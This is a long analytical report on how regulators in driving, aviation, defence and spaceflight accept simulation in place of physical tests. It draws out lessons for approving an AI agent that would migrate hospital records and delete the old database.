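A single legal limit on timing errors would be too strict for some tests and too lax for others, and it would not help judge errors in tyre grip. Suppose a simulated camera detects a cyclist a tenth of a second earlier than the real one would. The real car would then stop about 1.4 metres further on than the simulated car at 50 km/h, and about 28 centimetres further on at 10 km/h. If the simulated car stopped five metres short of the cyclist, the error is harmless at either speed. If it stopped one metre short, the real car would hit the cyclist at the higher speed.

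A manufacturer helps to set the threshold its own simulator must meet, so it could choose a lenient one. The law partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to define the threshold while it analyses the simulator and then show in validation that the simulator meets it, much as NASA's handbook advises. The authority must review the documents and may, but need not, run physical tests of the complete simulator. In practice, the system's strictness therefore depends a good deal on whether the authority's staff can tell a reasonable tolerance from a generous one.

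### Why a bus frame is easier to simulate than a driver

European rules allow wider use of simulation for structural questions. Under Annex VIII of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, a manufacturer can replace certain physical tests with calculations if the authority agrees. It must first show that its mathematical model produces results comparable to those of a physical test. If it later changes the model in a way that could undermine this comparison, the authority can require a new comparison.

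As a typical example, UN rules accept a computer simulation of a bus rollover test as equivalent to the physical test. In the physical test, a platform tips the bus into a shallow ditch, and the frame must not crush the space around the passengers.

A falling bus is much easier to model than driving. The rules specify how the bus falls, the engineers know its shape and materials, and they can check the model by testing a single joint or section of the frame. The model also only has to predict how far the metal bends in one kind of accident.

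Each decision a driving system makes changes what its sensors detect next. If the simulated camera shows a pedestrian slightly too clearly, the car may brake earlier, the simulated driver behind may react differently, and within seconds the simulation can have little in common with the real situation. Other road users also respond to the car, and no one has an equation for their behavior. Unlike the bus frame, the driving system can also change after approval, through software updates.

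An AI agent that migrates records is more like the driving system than the bus, because each of its actions changes what it finds next and its supplier can update it. So although regulators let a calculation replace a physical test for the bus, that precedent does little to support letting an agent act on simulation alone.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving with closely aligned requirements. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Countries in a 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Those in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, set global technical regulations, and each government then decides what to put into its own law.

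According to the meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, established the global technical regulation by consensus on 24 June, and three countries abstained. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

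Both texts are built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The manufacturer has to run an audited system for managing safety, show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and monitor its vehicles once they are on the road. The vehicle must be at least as safe as one driven by "a competent and careful human driver", as Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* puts it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, found no numerical performance requirements in it. One of the draft's general requirements is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

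Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach is understandable for a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance, but it also relies more on the judgment of the people who review the safety case.

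Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* reproduces several paragraphs of No. 185. Foretellix sells software for testing driverless cars, so it has an interest in presenting the rules as demanding. One paragraph requires assessors to check "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars (virtual, track, real-world)". Coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle could meet. The manufacturer has to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge its coverage reasonable, so here too it proposes its own targets and has to justify them.

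It makes sense to judge the three kinds of test together, because each can fill gaps in the others. But coverage shows only which situations the manufacturer tested, and the simulator may have misrepresented them. Simulating a thousand foggy junctions would increase coverage even if the simulated fog were far too easy to see through. High coverage is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked the simulator's accuracy in those situations.

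GlobalAutoRegs summarises a late amendment, from June, that requires manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations. The same set of changes clarifies that the detailed track-test provisions apply when such confirmatory testing "is conducted or required", which seems to leave the authority more discretion than the EU's fixed list of witnessed tests.

Draft guidance proposed by the European Commission would go further. Its April wording, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let an authority do its confirmatory testing virtually, within the simulator's scope. The forum may vote on the draft in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If the wording survives, an authority might check a manufacturer's simulated results by running more simulations. That could expose carelessly chosen scenarios, but it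 would not expose an error in the simulator if the authority used the manufacturer's own. To find such an error, the authority would need physical tests or at least an independently built simulator.

### The United States lets manufacturers certify themselves

American manufacturers don't need approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and enforce the standards afterwards. As of March 2026, according to Sidley, no federal regulation dealt specifically with automated driving systems. No federal official has to decide whether a manufacturer's simulator is good enough before the car is on the road, though state and local officials do regulate driverless cars in some places.

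The US vote for the global regulation doesn't change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the government is now expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written notice explaining why if it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own rules. By law, federal standards must be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the usual sense.

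Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that it saw value in safety cases but worried that combining them with self-certification, without independent review, could turn them into "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked how anyone would measure whether a car drove as safely as a competent and careful human. Both points are fair. A safety case shows the manufacturer's reasoning, but this is useful only if someone outside the company examines the case and has the power to reject it.

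The American system does produce evidence from real roads, because NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Consumer Reports wants them to report miles driven as well, since ten crashes in a million miles is a far worse record than ten in a hundred million.

Real driving reveals faults that no simulator contains, which is one argument for the American approach. But it puts other road users at risk, and they haven't agreed to take part. The approach also depends on being able to correct mistakes afterwards. A recall can fix the cars that haven't crashed yet, but an action that happens only once can't be corrected this way.

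### How well do simulated and real driving tests agree?

All these rules assume that engineers can measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measured this gap in driving tests or tried to reduce it.

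They distinguish two ways in which a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if it is less demanding than real driving and misses a failure, and it raises a false alarm if it reports a failure that would not happen on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time and may keep a safe car off the road, but false confidence is worse when someone is about to permit an irreversible action.

The difference affects how one should read a comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers run 100 paired trials, doing each test once in simulation and once on a track:

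| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 87 | 3 |
| Failed in simulation | 4 | 6 |

The simulation and track results agree in 93 of the 100 trials, but the simulator missed three of the car's nine failures on the track. A manufacturer could truthfully report either figure. Since the EU lets manufacturers propose their own measures of agreement, an authority should ask how many real failures the simulator missed.

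According to the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, failures found in simulation may carry over only partially to the matching physical vehicle. Results for the same driver-assistance system can also differ between simulators, and between simulation and reality. Some simulators give different results when they repeat the same test. Testing a driving system on recorded images may also reveal different failures from letting it drive, because the recording doesn't change when the car steers.

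The 235 studies don't yield one typical size for the gap. An average would not be very useful, because a simulator that accurately predicts braking on a dry road may not accurately predict whether a car will detect a cyclist at dusk.

About 76% of the 235 studies in the review tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by making traffic scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Nearly all (94%) reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four families: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe.

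A simulation can become more lifelike without becoming a better guide to safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera image with a simulated one and find differences in the road markings, the vehicles and the general appearance. Only a separate test can show whether any of these differences changes how the car drives. Even in the studies that use several kinds of measure, the measures alone don't show which differences changed a test from a pass to a fail.

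Small model cars allow cheap physical comparisons because they have real sensors and motors, and a crash does little damage. But success with them doesn't show that the results hold for a full-size car. A manufacturer that has to justify its tolerance to an authority will therefore get limited help from published research, and will probably have to run paired trials with its own vehicle.

### Staged release

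Driverless car companies test on roads and with limited groups of riders, as well as in simulation, before opening a service to everyone. The driverless-taxi company Waymo runs new versions of its software in simulations of situations recorded on the road, and alters those situations to see what would have happened if, for example, another car had been going faster. It also tests on closed tracks and on public roads with a trained person at the wheel. It began giving rides to volunteers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. In San Francisco it started with its own employees, then admitted selected members of the public, and opened the service to everyone in June 2024.

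Each stage limits how many people a hidden fault could hurt and produces real data that engineers can use to correct the simulator before the next stage. San Francisco's hills and crowded streets were unlike the roads the cars had driven in suburban Phoenix, so starting again with a small group of riders made sense even after years of driverless service elsewhere.

European law has a version of this. The limit of 1,500 registrations a year keeps the early fleets small. Manufacturers must immediately report any crash in which the automated system was driving and someone needed medical assistance. They have a month to report other serious problems, such as a car that drove outside its permitted conditions or failed to reach a safe stop when necessary. Every year they must also show that the vehicles' record on the road is consistent with the safety performance assessed before approval. A mismatch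 would mean that part of the assessment, quite possibly the simulator, was wrong.

Deploying a fleet after type approval is therefore mostly reversible. The authority approves a kind of vehicle that will make many separate trips, and if the first few thousand go badly, the manufacturer can stop the rest. Any deaths in those early trips are still irreversible. The hospital can stage the transfer of its records in much the same way, moving them one ward at a time and correcting the mock-up as it learns. Deleting the old database ward by ward would also limit the damage from a fault that appears quickly, but if the fault takes a year to appear, every ward's old records may be gone by then.

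## What do aviation authorities accept from simulation?

Aircraft makers test in stages, as car makers can by starting with a few vehicles on quiet roads, but they can't crash-test every version of every seat, and some manoeuvres are too dangerous to fly on purpose. Aviation authorities therefore accept simulation for several purposes. One is training airline pilots to fly a type of aircraft that is new to them. This resembles the hospital's problem fairly closely, because a pilot's first flight in the new type may carry passengers.

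### When can a model replace a test flight?

Certification by analysis means using a model in place of some of the physical tests needed to approve an aircraft. US law allows this for the rules on how a large aircraft flies. Under eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, the manufacturer must either test an aircraft of the type or use calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing".

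The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, generally prefers flight tests. FAA's *AC 25-7D* (2018), a guide to flight testing, describes situations in which simulation may do instead:

- a flight would be too risky even after precautions, such as practising the landing in the air at a safe height
- the conditions are too hard to find, such as a strong crosswind at the moment a system fails
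- the simulation adds to a reasonably broad programme of real flights
- engineers want to know whether a result repeats, or how a range of pilots would cope

Flight data must support the simulator in the conditions of interest, but the data need not come from the exact point in question, which may be unsafe to reach. The FAA also wants a more faithful simulator the closer the aircraft comes to failing the requirement. The same error matters more when the margin is smaller, as with the simulated car and the cyclist.

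Test flights can be fatal. Button's article on certification by analysis in *Aerospace America* opens with a Gulfstream G650 that took off on a test in April 2011 with one engine deliberately at idle. It crashed, killing all four people on board. Investigators found that Gulfstream had overestimated the angle at which the wing would stall near the ground, and the crew had planned the test around that wrong prediction.

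Authorities can let engineers extrapolate further from test data as a model's predictions prove accurate. Engineers measure an aircraft's take-off distance at one airport and then calculate it for others, where the air is thinner or denser. The FAA used to let them extend the results to airports up to 6,000 feet higher or 3,000 feet lower than the test runway. Beyond that, they had to add 2% to the distance for every further 1,000 feet. Years of comparing models with measured performance then showed that the accuracy of the result depends mostly on how well engineers have modelled the engines, so the fixed limits became much less necessary. Limits on weight remain. When a manufacturer seeks approval for a heavier version of an existing aircraft, it can extend most take-off and landing results only 5% beyond the heaviest weight it originally tested.

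### Seats that need no second crash test

To test an aircraft seat, engineers mount it on a sled with a crash-test dummy strapped in and subject it to the forces of a survivable crash. According to the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), the certification rule also accepts "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat".

The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018, since amended) describes how a manufacturer can use a computer model in place of a crash test for certain modified versions of a seat. The manufacturer first crash-tests a baseline seat, usually the most critical one in a family of similar designs. It then models the seat and the dummy and checks that the model reproduces the test results.

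The FAA suggests how close the match should be, though a manufacturer can agree different figures with it before the programme starts:

| Measurement on the dummy | Legal limit | Allowed difference between model and test | Highest model result recommended for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression of the lower spine | 1,500 lb | 10% | 1,430 lb |
| Head injury score | 1,000 | 100 points | 890 |
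| Compression of the thigh bone | 2,250 lb | 10% | No separate figure |

The figures in the last column allow for the fact that crash tests of the same seat give slightly different results. Repeated tests of seat cushions vary by about 125 lb either way. The FAA treats that 250 lb range as six standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 42 lb. In a normal distribution, 95% of results lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the highest acceptable result is:

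1,500 − (1.645 × 42) ≈ 1,430 lb

If the model's spine load was too low in the original comparison, the manufacturer also subtracts the shortfall. For a model that was 50 lb too low, the prediction for the modified seat can be at most 1,380 lb. This rule is sensible, but the FAA applies it only to an older dummy, the Hybrid II. With the FAA Hybrid III, a model could predict 1,270 lb where the test measured 1,400 lb and still be within 10%. With the same error on a modified seat, a prediction of 1,430 lb would mean a real load of 1,560 lb, which is over the legal limit. The 70 lb margin covers variation between tests and leaves little room for model error.

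Other restrictions make up for some of this. The FAA won't accept a model that engineers validated only against another validated model, so the evidence always leads back to a real crash. It also won't accept results from a four-legged seat as validation for a model of a three-legged one. If the manufacturer changes the software version or the type of computer, it should revalidate the model.

The permitted changes also depend on how much strength a part has to spare. Engineers express this as a margin of safety, where 0.4 means the part could carry 40% more than its design load. If a part on the tested seat had a margin of 0.5 or less, a modification may reduce the margin by at most a quarter, for example from 0.4 to 0.3. Significant changes to how the seat attaches to the floor need new crash tests, because joints are hard to model and the whole seat depends on them.

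The FAA warns that if engineers have compared a model only with tests in which nothing broke or bent permanently, there is little reason to trust it to predict a failure. A thousand clean runs in the hospital's mock-up have the same weakness. The hospital's engineers could check whether the mock-up reproduces a fault that damaged records in another hospital's migration, such as the lost colonoscopy intervals.

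### How far can engineers stretch a structural model?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tried to set out similar principles for the whole structure of a large aircraft in a draft memorandum, *Modelling & Simulation* (2020). The draft covers risks including metal fatigue, bird strikes and emergency landings on water. Most manufacturers already combine testing and calculation to prove that a structure can withstand these, and EASA wrote the draft because they wanted to calculate more and test less.

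EASA describes a pyramid of tests that starts with many small samples of material, moves on to joints and larger components, and may finish with a complete aircraft. Engineers compare the model with the test results at every level, so that errors show up while they are still easy to trace. The analysts should make their predictions before they see the results. Otherwise they may adjust the model until it fits one set of results, and it may then fail on the next.

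EASA reports that engineers commonly accept a model if its deformations are within 5% of measured values and its strains are within 10%, but the agency does not treat these as hard limits. Its draft also notes that even when the uncertainty ranges of the model and the test overlap completely, "both could still be wrong".

A design that nobody has tested is a harder problem, and EASA distinguishes three cases. If the new use lies within the domain of validation, the maker can use the model without new test data. If it lies wholly outside, as when a maker replaces a metal structure with a composite one and wants to predict a bird strike, the model needs new test data. The most difficult cases lie partly inside the domain, such as a heavier version of an approved aircraft. The maker and EASA then have to judge whether the designs are similar enough. One suggestion is to set a trigger for more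 testing, such as a predicted strain above 80% of the maximum allowed. EASA also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one, which a maker could miss by comparing each version only with the previous one.

Aviation authorities still require some test flights. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear a wing apart within seconds. Engineers calculate when it will occur, but European rules also require flight tests for it, except for design changes that have an insignificant effect on flutter. Manufacturers may also have to measure the forces on the wings and tail in flight to check the model that predicted them.

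In a 2018 talk, FAA specialist Patrick Safarian argued for more analysis because engineers can learn much more from a good validated analysis than from a test (Digital Engineering, *Live from CAASE*, 2018). A model can cover thousands of conditions, while a crash test covers one. EASA agrees that more analysis could make aircraft safer, but it calls modern software "deceivingly simple to use", and inexperienced analysts can easily produce results that look convincing but are nonsense.

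Progress has been slow. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* shows that the agency was still dealing with comments on its draft in December 2025. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* still described certification by analysis as a "long-pursued idea" that had yet to materialise. Regulators have mostly let models extend a set of tests, as with the seats, and have rarely let them replace the whole set.

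### A first flight with passengers on board

A pilot who moves to a new type of airliner needs a qualification called a type rating. The training normally ends with several take-offs and landings in a real aircraft without passengers. In zero flight-time training, the pilot does these in a simulator instead, so the pilot's first take-off in the real aircraft can be on an ordinary airline flight.

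The simulator has to match the aircraft. Engineers record real test flights, feed the same control movements into the simulator and compare the results. For a normal landing, the usual standard allows a difference of 3 knots in airspeed, 1.5 degrees in pitch, 1.5 degrees in the angle at which the wing meets the air, and 10 feet or 10% in height. The operator repeats this and many other tests over each year, because the simulator's behavior can drift away from the aircraft's.

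The pilot must also have flown similar aircraft. The European rule counts experience on airliner-class jets, or on turboprops that weigh at least 10 tonnes or have more than 19 passenger seats. Two pilots must normally fly the aircraft together. The amount required depends on the simulator:

| Simulator level | Earlier experience required |
|---|---|
| C, or an older equivalent | 1,500 flight hours or 250 airline flights |
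| D, the highest, or an older equivalent | 500 flight hours or 100 airline flights |

A better simulator therefore reduces the earlier experience a pilot needs by 1,000 hours, but even the best one doesn't remove the requirement. Jordan uses the same figures and also requires extra simulator training for pilots who switch between turboprops and jets, according to *Approval of airplane ZFT type rating training courses*, a document from its aviation regulator, CARC.

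The last condition is supervision. In Europe, an instructor must sit in the other pilot's seat for the first four take-offs and landings in the real aircraft. The pilot must also complete six take-offs and landings in the simulator within 21 days of passing the skill test, and normally starts supervised airline flying in that time. BAA Training, a training company, offers its course only to pilots who already work for an airline.

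Under these conditions, the first flight relies much less on simulator training than it might seem. The pilot has already landed airliners hundreds of times, so the simulator only has to teach what is different about this aircraft. The instructor can take over, and if an approach goes badly the crew can climb away and try again. The hospital's agent would lack comparable experience unless it had migrated real records elsewhere. Even then, as with the diabetes simulator, the precedent would support a supervised transfer of records but not the deletion.

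Good agreement with flight data qualifies a simulator only for training. A manufacturer that wants to use a qualified training simulator as evidence about an aircraft must justify that use separately, according to the engineering body SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025).

European regulators have decided that a single level is too crude a description of a training simulator. *EASA Overhauls Flight Training Simulation Regs, Creating Flexible Approach* (Lynch, 2026) reports that, under a framework announced in July 2026, each device will have a "capability signature" that lists its features and how faithful each one is. Airlines and training schools will be able to choose a device for a particular task. This is an improvement because even superb graphics don't help a pilot learn how heavy the controls feel. NASA is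 right not to combine its credibility scores for the same reason.

### The F-35 and the limits of simulated combat

American law on military testing is stricter than the civil rules in one respect. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons programme can't move beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, in which military crews use the weapon in realistic combat conditions. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing.

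Testing the F-35 fighter required both real flights and simulation. Test ranges could not reproduce the number and variety of air defences and enemy aircraft that the jet might meet in a major war, so the Pentagon planned to run the hardest trials in a simulator. In 2015 it abandoned a simulator that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had been developing and switched to a government project, the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland.

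Formal operational testing began in December 2018, and the Pentagon expected to decide on full-rate production a year later. But the simulator wasn't ready, and engineers still had to validate it against data from real flights. Pilots completed the 64 simulated trials in September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, more than four years late.

The Pentagon deserves credit for waiting for a validated simulator instead of counting trials in an unfinished one. But the wait had limited effect, because Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft at the "low" rate and had delivered nearly a thousand by the time of the decision. A serious fault found in the simulated trials would have meant modifying most of those aircraft. Delaying the hospital's deletion would achieve just as little if staff were already relying on the new system.

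### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake turbulence. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other, several times in about seven seconds. The rudder is the hinged part of the tail fin that swings the nose left and right. These reversals loaded the fin to about twice the maximum expected in service, and it broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on the Airbus A300 and five on the ground.

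The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, concluded that the rudder inputs were unnecessary and excessive. It named two contributing factors: the design of the A300-600's rudder controls, which were very sensitive at that speed, and parts of American's training programme for recovering from upsets.

In one simulator exercise, the aircraft rolled steeply when it met the wake of a large jet. To guarantee the roll, the simulator briefly suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls, so a pilot who tried a normal correction saw nothing happen and could easily learn to push harder. The NTSB thought the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does, and taught him responses that would have a very different effect in a real aircraft. The simulator also did not calculate whether the tail would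 survive, so a pilot could reverse the rudder violently and keep flying.

How much the training mattered is open to dispute. Airbus put more blame on the training, and American put more on the rudder design. A captain who flew with the same first officer in 1997 gave investigators an account that supports Airbus. He said the first officer had used the rudder aggressively in another aircraft's wake and, when challenged, had said the training programme taught him to. Also in 1997, aircraft makers and the FAA wrote to American with concerns about the programme, including its emphasis on the rudder.

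The simulator had been validated for ordinary flying, but the airline used it for a different exercise, with some of its behaviour deliberately altered. It could therefore have passed every test of a normal take-off and landing and still have been wrong for this exercise. A false result did more harm here than it would have in an engineering study, because a pilot learned a habit from it and took that habit into a real cockpit.

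US rules now deal with part of this problem. A simulator used for upset training must show the instructor whether the manoeuvre is still inside the range that flight tests support and whether the pilot is exceeding the aircraft's limits. This display resembles the warning that NASA requires on results from outside the domain of validation, but it appears while someone can still act on it.

### The 737 MAX

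Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

Boeing knew that MCAS might activate by mistake, and it used a simulator to find out how pilots would respond. Its engineers made the simulated tail move as MCAS would have. The pilots felt the control column grow heavier, saw the nose drop and saw a wheel beside them turn as the tail moved. Boeing concluded that airline pilots would recognise the problem and correct it with a familiar procedure. It also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would correct each in turn.

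In a real failure, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS, made one pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that caused it, so they included none of these alerts. By then two aircraft had crashed after such failures: Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

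In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic", according to a US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within a few seconds. The test should have counted heavily against that assumption, since the test pilot faced only one problem and airline crews would have less experience and more alarms to deal with.

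More flight data would not have exposed the mistake, because even in a simulator that reproduced the aircraft's motion perfectly, the tests would have shown how pilots handle a much simpler emergency than the one that killed people. Validating the scenario is separate from validating the simulator, and requires tracing every effect a fault would have. Separately, Boeing said in May 2019 that it had corrected the software of the MAX's training simulators, which had failed to reproduce some flight conditions.

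The hospital's engineers could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. They might delete one allergy from a record in the mock-up, see that the agent notices, and conclude that it copes with missing data. In the real hospital, the allergy might be missing because of a failing network connection that also delays prescriptions, repeats other records and fills the agent's log with errors. A better test would cut the connection in the mock-up and let that cause the other faults.

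## How are first space flights approved without a full rehearsal?

A new orbital rocket can't be tested the way a new aircraft can, with a gentle first flight and slightly faster ones on later days. Engineers can fire its engines on a stand and shake its structure in a laboratory, but its stages first separate at high speed in thin air on a real launch, and nobody can call the rocket back. Companies still get permission to launch new rockets, although many of them fail. In the United States, the FAA grants that permission based on whether the launch is safe for the public, and leaves the company to judge whether the rocket will reach orbit.

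### What a launch licence requires

The FAA's rules are in Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that all launch and reentry licensing would now take place under Part 450, which combines four older sets of rules. The safety limits, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, apply to each launch separately:

| Who is at risk | Limit for one launch |
|---|---|
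| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Workers at neighbouring sites as a whole | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one worker at a neighbouring site | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in a million chance of a hit by dangerous debris |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. The expected number of casualties is an average over many imaginary repetitions of the launch, so a launch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one casualty, and no chance of causing more, would be exactly at the public limit.

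Nobody could check a figure this small by watching launches, so companies calculate it. They simulate how the rocket flies normally, how it might go off course, how it would break up, where the pieces would fall and how many people would be there. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected casualties = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Each p is the chance of one kind of failure, and the c beside it is the average number of casualties if that failure happens.

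The FAA requires the method to give results "consistent with or more conservative than" those from earlier accidents, tests or more detailed models. The company must also explain how closely the conditions behind these benchmarks resemble the planned launch, which is similar to how NASA's simulation standard treats the domain of validation. In the FAA's *Flight Safety Analysis (FSA) Workshop #2* (2024), officials showed an example of a description they would reject, a single sentence saying that an in-house tool calculates where debris lands, allowing for air density and wind. An acceptable description names the equations, inputs and published references, so that two engineers would read it the same way.

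This test is one-sided, since a model that exaggerates the danger can pass. That makes sense for protecting the public, but which assumption is cautious depends on where people are. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular from 2025, gives the example of a rocket whose failures probably divide evenly between its two stages, give or take ten percentage points. The company should assume that 60% of failures happen in the first stage if it launches from Vandenberg in California, where more people are exposed during that stage's flight, but 40% if it launches from Cape Canaveral in Florida, where the second stage exposes more people.

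### How likely is a new rocket to fail?

For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, Part 450 requires the estimated chance of failure to account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The FAA has in effect made using a reference class a legal requirement. A company can still estimate the chance of failure from the reliability of each part, but it must show that the result agrees with the historical record.

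This is justified because new rockets have failed much more often than such models predicted, as Cross and Vesely (2018) point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. The models usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have exposed many of its faults. They tend to miss or underestimate design errors, poor quality control and installation errors. The FAA also warns in its draft that a system's actual reliability is usually far below what its designers aimed for until the system is very mature.

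The difficulty is deciding which earlier rockets are similar. The draft recommends looking at the vehicle, how thoroughly its developer tries to remove faults before flight, and the organisation, including its safety culture and staff turnover. As an example, it divides the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. The last row of this table comes from Cross and Vesely.

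| Early flights | Failures | Flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operators, all | 19 | 67 | 28% |
| New operators, "high" group | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| New operators, "medium" group | 4 | 27 | 15% |
| New operators, "low" group | 5 | 26 | 19% |
| Experienced US developers | 15 | 151 | 10% |

The "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" group. The FAA concludes that these two groups are too similar to treat separately, while the "high" group is clearly different. This check and the draft's requirement of a logical reason for each grouping make it harder for a company to choose a favorable set of past cases.

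The draft gives no comparable figure for how often an experienced developer's next rocket fails. It mentions 33% only as part of a definition from earlier work, which counted a developer as experienced if at least one of its vehicles had a demonstrated failure chance of 33% or less.

Cross and Vesely's 10% is probably too low for a completely new design, and almost certainly too low for a new company. They counted the first two flights of American models between 1980 and 2017, and only when the developer already had at least five successful launches. They also counted a model as new if it had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different arrangement of strap-on boosters, so the sample includes nine versions of the Atlas 5.

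Cross and Vesely estimate a 13.4% chance that an imaginary new rocket with five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid motors would fail on its first flight. The estimate falls to 7% after one successful flight and to 1.3% after ten. A model that predicts a 1% chance of failure may therefore be reasonable for the eleventh or twelfth flight but badly wrong for the first.

The FAA's draft includes a check for whether a company's predicted chance of failure was too low. After a failure, the company counts the flights since the previous failure. If the number is less than 1 ÷ (1.5 × predicted chance of failure), the company should reconsider its method. For a rocket with a predicted chance of 1%, two failures within 66 flights would trigger this. The check requires two failures, so it can't be used before the first launch.

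### A launch that can pass even if the rocket fails

Suppose a company's model gives its new rocket a 1% chance of failure, while the record of similar rockets suggests 10% or more. Suppose also that a failure would cause 0.005 casualties on average without any protection, but 0.00005 if the company clears people from the danger area and can end a flight that goes off course. Both casualty figures are invented.

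| Chance of failure | Expected casualties, no protection | Expected casualties, with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| 10% | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 28% | 0.0014 | 0.000014 |
| 71% | 0.0036 | 0.000036 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The limit is 0.0001. Without protection, the launch passes only if the FAA accepts the company's 1% estimate of the chance of failure. If the chance is 10%, the risk is five times the limit. With protection, the launch passes even if the rocket is certain to fail. The company and the FAA could therefore disagree about the rocket's reliability and still agree that the launch should go ahead, because permission can rest on limiting the harm from a failure.

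The FAA's draft applies this idea to some simple reentry capsules. A company can assume that every foreseeable kind of failure is certain to happen in each phase of flight where it is possible. The failure probabilities then add up to more than 100%, which is impossible, but the FAA accepts this because the assumption is cautious. A company using this method needs neither flight history nor an argument that the capsule is reliable.

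Part 450 also has a separate rule for disasters, because an unlikely disaster barely changes the expected number of casualties. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties adds only 0.0001. For each phase of flight, the company must either be ready to abort the flight, show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, or demonstrate from experience that the vehicle is reliable enough. A new rocket has no flight record to support the third option. A confident prediction of success doesn't help with the second, because the casualties are calculated as if the failure had already happened.

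### Hazard areas and flight abort

Before a launch, the company works out which areas of land, sea and air need warnings, controls or evacuation. On land, these include anywhere a person's chance of becoming a casualty would exceed 1 in 1,000,000. At sea, they include areas where dangerous debris would have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing on or near a ship.

Flight abort ends the flight of a rocket that strays too far from its planned path, often by shutting down the engines or breaking the rocket up with explosives. Engineers set the limits in advance, allowing for the delay before the abort system acts and for the possible loss of tracking data. The casualty calculation has to include the possibility that the abort system fails.

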